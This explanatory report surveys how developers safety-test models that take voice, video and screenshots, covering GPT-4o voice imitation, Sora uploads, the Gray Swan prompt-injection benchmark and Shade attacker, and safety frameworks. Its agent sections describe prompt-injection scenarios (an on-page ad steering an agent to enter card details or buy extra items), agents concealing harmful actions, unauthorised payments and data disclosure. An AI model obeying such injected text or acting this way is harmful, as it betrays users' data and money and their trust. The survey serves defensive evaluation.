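The released model responded correctly 84% of the time, up from 60% for the early version. Unlike the identification results, this score combines two opposite mistakes: refusing questions the model should answer, such as one about a speaker's accent, and answering questions it should refuse, such as whether a job applicant sounds intelligent. The first is unhelpful, but the second could lead an employer to reject someone. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the errors were of each kind.

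### Copying the user's voice

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice when it replied, without anyone asking it to. Tests with typed requests couldn't have revealed this, because the model needs a sample of the voice to copy. The same ability could help a fraudster who uploads a recording of someone and asks the model to speak as that person.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use only a few preset voices, which it made with actors. It also added a classifier, a program that checks the sound while the model is speaking and cuts it off if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the chosen voice. Its alarms were correct 96% of the time in English and 95% in other languages.

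Those last two figures probably make the classifier look more accurate than it is in everyday use, because the share of correct alarms depends on how common the problem is. OpenAI's test deliberately included many wrong voices, but they are rare in everyday use. Suppose GPT-4o slips into the wrong voice in one conversation out of 10,000, and the classifier wrongly interrupts one in 1,000. There would then be about ten false alarms for every correct one. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier may cut off more conversations than necessary when people speak languages other than English.

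### Accents, noise and interruptions

OpenAI lists several ways in which testing with synthetic speech could mislead. Voice Engine might mispronounce a prompt and so cause a wrong answer. Equations and code are awkward to read aloud, so OpenAI left out or rewrote prompts that contained them. Most importantly, a synthetic voice reading a script may not resemble real users, who have different intonations and moods and may have a television or other people talking in the background.

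OpenAI checked one of these differences, accent. It collected voice samples from 27 English speakers from many countries, used Voice Engine to produce test prompts in those voices, and compared GPT-4o's results with its results for three of OpenAI's system voices. GPT-4o did slightly worse on general knowledge and common sense with the more varied voices, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI also found no difference in how consistently the model followed its safety rules.

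This is encouraging, but the test used computer imitations of the 27 people's voices, which may remove some of what makes an accent hard to follow. The samples were also all in English. The red teamers spoke many more languages, but OpenAI doesn't break down their findings by language.

Noise and interruptions are a bigger concern. OpenAI saw signs that GPT-4o became less safe when recordings were of poor quality or had echoes or background noise, and when someone interrupted the model as it was speaking. It calls the evidence on noise anecdotal and gives no figures for either problem. These conditions are common when people talk to a phone in a kitchen or on a bus. The high scores for spoken requests come from clean synthetic recordings, so they may overstate how safe GPT-4o was in such places. OpenAI could have measured the effect of noise with fairly little extra work by adding it to the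 existing recordings and running the test again.

Some red teamers also got GPT-4o to repeat misinformation and invent conspiracy theories aloud, and worried that an emotional voice would make false claims more convincing. OpenAI tested the model's persuasiveness in a survey of more than 3,800 people in American states without close Senate races. Audio clips voiced by GPT-4o shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by people, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effects had almost vanished. OpenAI rated the model's voice as a low persuasion risk and its text as a medium one, though it used somewhat different methods for the two.

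### An outside test of GPT-4o's hearing

*A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), by researchers outside OpenAI, reports a weakness that the card doesn't cover. GPT-4o was worse than most of the other models tested at recognising machine-generated speech. When asked whether phone calls were spam, it was right every time on two sets of recordings but only 15.79% of the time on a third, called "Promo". Most of the other audio models did about as well on Promo as on the other sets, so its recordings don't seem to have been unusually hard.

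The third set may have been very small, since 3 correct answers out of 19 would give 15.79%. GPT-4o didn't refuse any of these questions, so its low score reflects wrong answers. A confident wrong answer could be worse than a refusal for someone who plays the model a voicemail from a "grandson" in trouble and asks whether it is genuine.

This finding might make OpenAI's synthetic recordings slightly more credible as a test. If GPT-4o is poor at telling synthetic voices from human ones, it may respond to both in much the same way. This is only weak evidence, though, because a model can respond differently to two voices without being able to identify which one is synthetic.

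### Newer speech models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (March 2026) covers a model that holds spoken conversations and can process video at the same time. Google lists the six kinds of harmful content its policies forbid and says it ran automated tests, human tests by specialist teams, and ethics and safety reviews, but it doesn't report the results of any of them. For risks and safeguards, the card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, whose safety table has no row for speech.

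Google does give scores for the model's abilities, and one of those tests shows that it could make the missing comparison. ComplexFuncBench, a set of travel-booking tasks, originally used typed prompts. Google converted them to speech, much as OpenAI had done with its safety prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 90.8%. Converting the harmful prompts that Google already uses for its typed-request score should not be much harder. Google may have done so without publishing the results.

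The ability scores also suggest that a single safety score wouldn't be enough to cover every thinking setting. On Big Bench Audio, a test of understanding recordings, the model scored 95.9% when set to think at length and 70.5% when set to think as little as possible. Developers of voice products have good reason to choose the faster setting, since users dislike long pauses in a conversation. If safety falls along with understanding, a score from the slower setting would make those products look safer than they are.

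Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), published in August, covers three models that translate or transcribe speech. Google again lists the kinds of safety tests it ran without giving scores, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its policies and approach to testing. That card is a poor fit for translation, because Gemini 3 Pro shouldn't write a threat against someone, but a translation model should probably translate a spoken threat faithfully, especially if the listener is the person in danger. Google doesn't explain how its rules apply in such cases.

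Google is more forthcoming about ordinary mistakes. The translation model can struggle to detect the language when speakers have non-native accents or switch languages quickly, and it doesn't always ignore background noise. The transcription models can hallucinate, which could add words to a transcript that nobody spoke. OpenAI worried about some of the same conditions in 2024, but Google discusses them as limits on quality and gives no measure of their effect on safety.

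For severe risks, Google relies on tests of other models. It judged that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was unlikely to reach the danger levels in its safety framework because the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached them. It used a similar argument for the translation and transcription models. This argument is reasonable for knowledge of subjects like biology, which a model doesn't gain from adding speech, but less convincing for harms that depend on the voice itself, such as manipulating someone over a long, friendly phone call.

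On Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* product page, Google makes the broader claim that it checked its audio safeguards through "rigorous internal and external safety evaluations", including red teaming. The page gives no results and doesn't name the outside testers. In September, Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) announced newer conversational models in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*. Google has a separate card for that generation, so the gaps in the March and August cards don't show what it reports about those models.

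Anthropic counts voice dictation to Claude as text, so its text results should also apply to dictated requests if software transcribes them first. However, the software might drop a word such as "not", and Claude could not tell from the transcript that someone who said "I'm fine" was crying.

Outsiders can compare how a downloadable model responds to text and speech themselves. Alibaba's Qwen3 Omni, for example, is downloadable and accepts speech. A researcher could convert a public set of harmful prompts to audio with any good text-to-speech program and run both versions through the model. Adding street noise would fill the largest gap in OpenAI's 2024 tests.

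### Requests that unfold over time

Video can reveal things that no single picture does. Suppose someone films a woman leaving her office on several evenings and asks a model when she is usually alone. Each frame is a harmless picture of a person on a pavement. The danger comes from the pattern across frames, which a safety test made up of single images would never include. Sound complicates testing further, because a user might ask "Is this enough?" aloud while the camera shows a handful of pills.

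The last phase of red teaming for GPT-4o could have covered such cases, since 65 testers used video prompts in real-time conversations. OpenAI doesn't describe what they filmed or give any scores for video. In a footnote, it says its evaluations of text and vision found no risks beyond those in its cards for GPT-4 and GPT-4V, but the GPT-4V card dealt with still images.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live also accepts live video, but all three ability tests in its card use audio, so the scores don't measure how well the model understands video or how safely it responds. The cards for Google's general-purpose models have a similar gap. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepts video, and Google DeepMind refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for its approach to safety testing. The safety table in that card has no row for video.

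The image score is the closest substitute for a video score. Video usually reaches a model as still frames, so a model that recognises a weapon in a photograph will probably recognise one in a clip. But the score is weak evidence of whether the model can connect frames that look harmless individually, and Google doesn't claim otherwise.

On its product page for live dialogue, Google advertises a newer feature: a model that can watch a camera or screen, with the user's permission, and speak unprompted when its guidance would help. Safety tests normally start with a request and have a grader judge the reply, but here there may be no request. The model could do harm by commenting on a passer-by's appearance, or by saying nothing while the user reaches for the wrong bottle, and a harmful-request test wouldn't catch either mistake.

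### Robots

When a model guides a robot, misreading a scene may have physical effects, such as moving something heavy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), published in July, is the card for a model that helps robots understand their surroundings and plan what to do. The model accepts any combination of text, images, video and sound, and replies in text. Google built it on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which accepts the same kinds of input, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026).

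Google reports that the robotics model follows its content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash. It also reports "significant gains" on tests of following safety instructions and monitoring human safety, among others. Unlike the content policies, these tests address physical dangers, such as a robot putting a hot pan down next to a toddler.

Judging by its name, the test of monitoring human safety may come closest to testing events that unfold over time. To protect someone, a robot has to notice that they are walking towards it, which is easier to see in a video than in a photograph. Google doesn't describe the test in the card or say whether it uses video. It refers readers to the model's release announcement for the safety results, and to a technical report for newer tests of how the model acts and deals with uncertainty.

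Google also tells customers not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare, transport and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone or damage property. The precaution is sensible but leaves a lot to the customer's judgement, since even a robot arm in a family kitchen could hurt someone.

### Uploads to video generators

The main danger of a video generator is usually what users can make from the material they upload. Grok's altered photographs showed how much harm this can do with still images, and video is more convincing. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* had already identified misuse of people's likenesses as a risk of the first version of Sora, which could extend existing footage as well as create new videos.

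When OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, it dealt with much of this risk by limiting what users could upload. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI didn't allow video uploads at launch and restricted uploads of images that showed a realistic person. People who wanted to appear in videos could use a feature called cameo, which required their consent and let them control the use of their likeness.

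OpenAI also checked prompts and uploaded images before Sora 2 made a video, then checked the finished video's frames, sound transcript and description. If an upload seemed to show a child, OpenAI applied stricter rules to whatever the user made from it.

OpenAI tested the final check by running thousands of prompts from red teaming through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which tries to do whatever the user asks. OpenAI then measured how many of the unsafe videos its safeguards blocked and how many of the harmless ones they let through.

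| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Sexual content, with a likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |

The safeguards missed about one violent video in twenty. The product was probably safer than this, because earlier checks would have stopped many of the prompts before Sora 2 made anything. Those earlier checks are the ones that examine uploaded photographs, and OpenAI gives no figures for them. Red teamers tried forbidden uploads, and OpenAI used their findings to adjust its filters, but it doesn't report how many of the uploads got through.

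The score for sexual content with a likeness is reassuring, but it doesn't measure whether OpenAI could detect a lack of consent, which no filter can determine from the picture. A man might be delighted by a video of himself dancing at a wedding if his sister made it, but humiliated if a colleague did. OpenAI's cameo rules addressed this by asking the person in the video, which is much better than using a program to infer consent.

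OpenAI loosened its restrictions less than six months later. In *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026), the company announced that users could upload photographs of family and friends and turn them into videos, after declaring that the people shown had consented. It said these videos faced stricter rules than those made with cameos, and that images of children faced even stricter rules.

A declaration is weaker protection than cameo, because the person who gives it is the one who wants the video. Someone planning to humiliate a former partner would still tick the box. The stricter filters may have made up for this, but OpenAI published no test results with the announcement, and the likeness score in the card dates from before the change. The new policy didn't last long. OpenAI has added a notice to the same page saying Sora was no longer available as of 26 April.

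Google's Gemini Omni lets users upload up to ten seconds of video for the model to edit or extend, according to the developer documentation, *Gemini Omni Flash*. OpenAI ruled this out when it launched Sora 2. A user could upload a real clip of someone at an office party and ask the model to "make her stumble". As with Grok's photographs, the typed instruction alone doesn't reveal the harm. A useful test would measure how often Google's safeguards block such edits to clips of real people.

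## How are agents that read a screen tested?

A model that operates a computer works in a loop. Software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing text. The software carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. Booking a dentist's appointment might take thirty rounds, and in each one the model has to interpret the latest screenshot to decide what to do next.

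An agent can't ignore all the text on a screen, because it has to follow some of it to do its task. When a booking page displays "Choose a date to continue", the agent should choose a date, but it should ignore an advertisement on the same page with instructions to enter the user's card number on another site. Neither instruction comes from the user, and both reach the model in the same screenshot. Developers train models to tell such instructions apart, but nothing in the screenshot reliably marks which ones to follow.

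When Anthropic introduced computer use in October 2024, it advised customers to take extra precautions against prompt injection. These included limiting the agent's access to sensitive data and the internet, and having a person oversee sensitive tasks, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish results from the same outside benchmark, which is unusual for tests that involve images.

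### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, made the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed) and several AI developers. The attacks came from public competitions. In one, 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

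The competition had 41 scenarios. In each, an agent was partway through an ordinary task when it read something the attacker controlled. Eighteen scenarios involved tool use, in which the agent sends requests to services such as email and gets text back. Fifteen involved coding. In the other eight, the agent used screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard to operate a mock website, such as a booking system. The attacker's words appeared somewhere on the site that an outsider might control, such as an advertisement. In one of these eight, the user wanted one pack of coffee and the attacker wanted the agent to buy three.

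A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also checked the agent's final message, and the attack counted as a success only if the message concealed what had happened. The published success rates therefore leave out some harmful actions that still affect the user, such as when an agent buys three packs of coffee instead of one and says so. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the attack success rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and the paper's figures imply that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

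In other ways, the competition was harder on the models than everyday use would be. Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked developers to turn off any filters around their models. But an attacker couldn't respond to what the agent did and try again in the same conversation.

Screens were not the weakest point overall. Attackers succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool use, 3.1% on computer use and 2.5% on coding. Two models did worse on screens than on tool use: Claude Opus 4.5, at 1.1% compared with 0.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 16.2% compared with 8.9%. (Dziemian and colleagues mention only Claude as an exception, although they report the Gemini figures too.)

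### From one attempt to fifteen

The benchmark tests newer models with attacks that succeeded in the competitions. For each scenario, Gray Swan estimates the chance that at least one attack works within 1, 10 or 15 attempts, then averages these estimates across scenarios.

More attempts raise the attack success rate because the attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would have a 5.8% chance of succeeding at least once. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, so an attack that fails once might work on a later attempt.

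Anthropic reports a slightly lower result for Claude Opus 5: 0.4% for one attempt, 3.6% for ten and 4.8% for fifteen. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, if 39 of 40 scenarios were completely safe and attacks on the last one worked 16% of the time, the average for one attempt would still be 0.4%. After 15 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in the weak scenario but nowhere else, so the average would be only 2.3%.

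An older result shows the same effect more strongly. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 30 attempts would almost always have been enough for one to succeed. Some scenarios must have withstood all 200. The 78.6% would fit 11 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in a similar test later.

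### The published results

The table below gives the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts. The figures for Haiku and Opus come from Anthropic's Transparency Hub, and those for Fable 5.1 come from its system card. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's card for Astra. A dash means the summary or the card's text gives no separate figure.

| Model | Overall | Computer use | Tool use | Coding | Attacks in the benchmark |
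|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | – | – | – | Not stated |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.1% | 24.4% | 4.0% | 0.2% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.0% | – | – | – | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1,804 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | – | – | – | 1,810 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | – | – | – | 1,810 |

Haiku 5.5's rate on screens is much higher than its overall score indicates, and Anthropic says most of the model's remaining vulnerability is there. This matters to customers because Anthropic advertises Haiku for browser use, among other things.

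The computer-use score probably rests on few scenarios. If the overall figure is a plain average, Fable 5.1's scores imply that computer use makes up about a fifth of the benchmark, or roughly eight of its 37 scenarios. With a similar mix, Haiku would score about 24% whether two screen scenarios nearly always failed within 15 attempts and the other six never did, or all eight failed a quarter of the time. Customers would want to know which is the case, because they could avoid two risky kinds of task more easily than a general weakness.

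The fall from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 probably exaggerates the improvement, because Haiku 4.5 was one of the 13 models that people attacked in the competition. Anthropic explains in the Fable 5.1 card that such models typically do worse on the benchmark because attackers often tailored their attacks to them, and it left some older models out of that card for this reason.

Developers may also have seen some of the attacks in advance. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, for research on defences. In the version of the benchmark that Dziemian and colleagues describe, these make up 48% of the attacks for Anthropic and 46% for OpenAI. Training on them would be a sensible way to protect users, but it would make the benchmark a weaker test of how a model handles new attacks.

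### Safeguards and versions

The table's figures, 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, don't show that Haiku 5.5 resists attacks better, because the two companies tested their models under different conditions and may have used different attacks.

OpenAI reports the result for Astra's "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). It doesn't say alongside the result which safeguards were enabled, or whether GPT-5.6 Sol had them too. If Sol didn't, the safeguards may account for part of the improvement from 27.0% to 8.5%.

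Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's extra protections against prompt injection, such as probes that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. In the test of Fable 5.1, however, Anthropic left on its usual filters for dangerous requests, which can hand a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of runs overall, including about half the coding runs but fewer than 10% of the computer-use runs, so Fable's computer-use score mostly reflects Fable itself.

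Results also depend on the version of the benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Opus 5's July card gave an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark, and the rate was 4.8%. The September test also let the filters pass requests to older models, but Anthropic found that this made little difference on the benchmark, so the new attacks probably explain most of the rise.

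Fable 5.1 and Astra are the closest match. Their cards came out two days apart, and both companies used attacks from the competitions of the first two quarters of 2026, with totals of 1,804 and 1,810. Anthropic's October summary doesn't state which version it used for Haiku 5.5.

Fable 5.1 is probably harder to attack than Astra. It scored 1.0% without the extra protections, while Astra scored 8.5% with safeguards on and would probably have done worse without them. This isn't certain, because a safeguard can backfire. In a separate coding test, for example, all the successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 worked on Opus 4.8, after a filter had passed the request to that model.

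The companies' published figures can't be compared for computer use alone, because OpenAI's text gives only the combined rate for Astra. If computer use makes up a fifth of the scenarios and the combined rate is 8.5%, the rate for computer use could be as high as about 40%.

### Google

Google appears to have published less about prompt injection than OpenAI or Anthropic. VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents, including Anthropic's card of 28 May 2026, and found that Google had published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models. It found one test from OpenAI, covering connections to outside services, and tests from Anthropic covering coding, tool use, computer use and browsers. The comparison is several months old and predates Gemini 4 Argon and Google's long safety report on it.

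Others have published results for Google's models. A chart in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card shows that attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. That was the lowest rate for any model from another developer, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, which may include safeguards. The card's text doesn't break down Gemini's result, so it is unclear whether Google has fixed the weakness that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed on screens in the competition.

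### An attacker that learns from practice

Attacks in a fixed benchmark become outdated, so Anthropic also uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through practice. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then runs it on the newest models. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios and 40 coding scenarios.

This table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting.

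| Model | Screens, no probes | Screens, with probes | Coding, no probes | Coding, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 1.93% | 9.70% | 2.42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.3% | 0.09% |

Three of the four models resisted Shade better on screens than in coding, the opposite of Haiku 5.5's pattern on the benchmark. But the probes helped less on screens, where they stopped less than a quarter of the otherwise successful attacks on Fable 5, compared with three quarters in coding. This may be because hidden instructions are harder to spot in a picture, although Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation. The probes can still work well on screens. When Sonnet 5 acted without reasoning first, they reduced the rate of successful attacks from 4.86% to 1.04%.

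In tests where Opus 5 read a screen, attacks succeeded 0.18% of the time when the model could reason and 3.57% when it couldn't. Earlier cards could have misled readers about the effect of reasoning, because Gray Swan discovered that the Claude 5 models had been able to reason in runs it had labelled "without thinking".

The low rates on screens may also reflect the attacker's limits, since Shade doesn't adapt to the newest model during the test. Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version for coding, which raised the success rate against Fable 5.1 without probes from 9.26% to 56.87%. Anthropic reports no result for a stronger version on screens.

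Attacks written by people seem to have worked much better against Haiku 5.5 than Shade's did, which is another reason for caution. Fewer than one in 1,000 of Shade's attempts succeeded against the model on screens. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed less than 1.5% of the time, but the benchmark figure is 24.4%. The scenarios may differ in difficulty, however.

### When the user is the attacker

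A computer-use agent can also help a user who wants to cause harm. Anthropic tests for this with 112 tasks in a closed-off environment. The tasks cover surveillance and collecting people's data without permission, creating and spreading harmful content, and large-scale abuse. Anthropic runs them without its product safeguards and reports how often each model refuses.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Source |
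|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.9% | Transparency Hub |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.6% | Transparency Hub |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79.5% | Transparency Hub |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.5% | Transparency Hub |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 87.5% | Transparency Hub |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85.71% | Fable 5.1 card |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% | Fable 5.1 card |

The two figures for Mythos 5.1 differ by two tasks out of 112. Anthropic doesn't explain why in its summary, but a difference this small could come from a rerun or an update to the test.

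Refusals fell much more from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, from about 105 of the tasks to about 89. Opus 5.5 is among the hardest Claude models to hijack, but it is more likely than Opus 5 to do harmful work when the user asks for it. Resistance to prompt injection doesn't protect people from misuse by the user, such as someone asking an agent to track a former partner.

In February 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had misused graphical user interfaces (GUIs) in ways that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was "likely less effective in GUI settings". The Decoder's explanation is that models learn to refuse harmful requests in conversation but don't fully apply this when they act through software. If so, the problem may have more to do with taking actions than with reading images.

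Anthropic's description of the 112 tasks doesn't mention a matching set of harmless ones, so the results don't show how often the model wrongly refuses harmless tasks. Anthropic's coding test includes 61 sensitive but permitted requests as well as 61 forbidden ones.

OpenAI also tests how its agents respond to harmful requests, including ones to plan violence or commit fraud, and reports that Astra acts more safely than Sol. It doesn't give a separate result for agents that work from a screen.

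### Harm without an attacker

In another test, OpenAI counts how often an agent causes an unintended result, such as disclosing data or making an unauthorised payment, even without a hostile user or outsider. The agent does computer and browser tasks in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Each task has a safe solution.

Astra did so in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then gave the models its products' default instructions, which specify when an agent should ask the user for approval. Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. The instructions reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but barely changed how often it disclosed data.

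Misreading the screen could cause some of these failures. For instance, an agent might misread an account number and pay the wrong supplier. OpenAI groups the failures by their consequences, so the results don't show how many had this cause.

### Pixels or page text

An agent can visit a website without seeing it, because software can extract the words and buttons from the page's code and send them to the model as text. Testing an agent this way is useful for security, but it doesn't show how the model handles images.

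| Test | What the agent works from | Does it test vision? |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, computer use | Screenshots | Yes |
| Gray Swan benchmark, tool use and coding | Text | No |
| Shade, computer use | A graphical interface | Very probably |
| Anthropic's browser test | Screenshots or text from the page | Partly |
| Anthropic's 112 harmful tasks | A graphical interface and typed commands | Partly |
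| OpenAI's workplace tasks | Not specified | Unclear |

The computer-use part of the Gray Swan benchmark is the clearest example of a test of agents that read a screen. Dziemian and colleagues left three models out of those scenarios because the models couldn't accept images. The attacks were text displayed on a page, so the results don't cover pictures that might mislead a model in other ways.

Anthropic's browser test is harder to interpret. In its 110 environments, the agent encounters the attack in a screenshot or in text taken from the page. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and with Anthropic's strongest protections none did. Anthropic doesn't report separate rates for screenshots and page text, so readers can't tell whether the model is more vulnerable to attacks in screenshots.

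The 112 harmful tasks are weaker evidence about vision because the model can refuse a typed request, such as one to spy on someone, before it sees a screenshot.

A model that reads images poorly can also look safe, as in Anthropic's Claude 3 exercise, because it can't follow an instruction that it can't read.

Images may not be the cause of Haiku 5.5's high rate on screens. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios in their competition were safer partly because they resembled the models' safety training. A more direct test would give an agent the same page and the same attack twice, once as a screenshot and once as text.

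## Do safety frameworks cover non-text inputs?

Neither of OpenAI's two safety frameworks mentions images, audio, video or modality. Both classify risks by the kind of severe harm and the model's capability, regardless of the form a request takes. Anthropic's danger levels work the same way. Whether these frameworks cover a photograph therefore depends on how one reads their very general wording, and on what the companies' tests and filters do in practice.

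Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's framework doesn't mention images, but each company writes its own, so those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may mention them.

### Harms and levels

OpenAI's August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 still linked to the version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dated 15 April 2025. The framework tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels for each, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without people when connected to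 the right equipment. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. It sorts risks into numbered tiers and counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The threshold in the Preparedness Framework is much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

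Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, describes four thresholds without naming any kind of input. A model meets the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can stand in for the few experts needed to develop new ones. The other two concern the automation of research and AI systems that could sabotage important work. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since rewriting it in February. The summaries of the first three revisions on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) don't mention kinds of input either.

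Safety frameworks organised around severe harms, such as thousands of deaths, leave out much of what can go wrong with images and audio. Using an AI model to undress a stranger in a photograph or copy a relative's voice can badly hurt the victim, but the harm is far smaller in scale. Companies handle such cases through their ordinary usage policies, and even a very thorough framework may not cover them.

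Persuasion used to be an exception. In 2024, OpenAI rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's voice and text separately. It stopped tracking persuasion in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework because the category didn't fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Governance Framework, but it calls its approach there "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI's frameworks therefore require the least pre-release testing for the severe risk where a model's voice probably matters most.

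### Two readings of the silence

On one reading, the thresholds already cover images because they depend on the result. If a model looks at a photograph of a failed experiment and gives a novice the help they were missing, that counts as meaningful help, because the definition makes no exception for requests that include pictures.

Other parts of the Preparedness Framework support this. OpenAI requires safeguards against malicious users to address "all plausible known vectors", meaning the routes by which someone could cause severe harm. An uploaded photograph is surely a plausible route, given that OpenAI tests its models on biology questions with images. OpenAI also wants its tests to approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of a model at its most capable settings, and such an attacker would presumably use photos or video. Finally, a "significant" new feature can require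 a new assessment of an existing model if the old one no longer applies, and the ability to process images or audio could well be such a feature.

OpenAI's framework can also be read as allowing the company to test only text, because the duty to test doesn't specify a type of input. OpenAI decides which routes are plausible and which tests are good enough. It lists examples of evidence that safeguards work, such as red teaming, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and records of how often jailbreaks are found in use. It could gather all of this evidence with typed prompts and still comply with the framework's wording. A group of OpenAI's leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

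Anthropic's wording is open to the same dispute. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that people won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm through "their usage of product surfaces". Image upload is part of a product's surface, so an argument that ignored images would be incomplete. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic distinguishes from its own plans, although it expects to keep meeting it for known weapons. For new weapons, it plans protections "covering the most likely vectors for this threat", which is narrower than OpenAI's "all plausible known vectors". If Anthropic judged that most would-be attackers type their questions, it could postpone protections for image inputs.

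The first reading seems closer to the purpose of these documents, since a company trying to prevent biological attacks would undermine that aim if it ignored images and video from users' phones. The second fairly describes what an outsider could hold a company to. A sentence requiring tests and safeguards to cover every kind of input a product accepts would settle the matter, but neither of OpenAI's frameworks has one.

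There are reasons not to list types of input in a safety framework. Anthropic writes that AI is changing too quickly for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and a fixed list of inputs could go out of date too. Some protections also work for any type of input. OpenAI accepts limiting access to trusted users as one way to address a risk, and a vetted laboratory is as trustworthy with photographs as with text. Limiting access doesn't help with products that anyone can use, where OpenAI has to rely on the model's refusals and on monitoring.

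OpenAI could also clear up the doubt without changing the framework. It has promised to publish the "scope of testing performed" for major releases, which could include a list of the types of input it tested.

### Virology questions with pictures

In practice, OpenAI uses images in one of its main tests of biological ability. The questions come from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements about it. The model must pick every true statement and no false ones.

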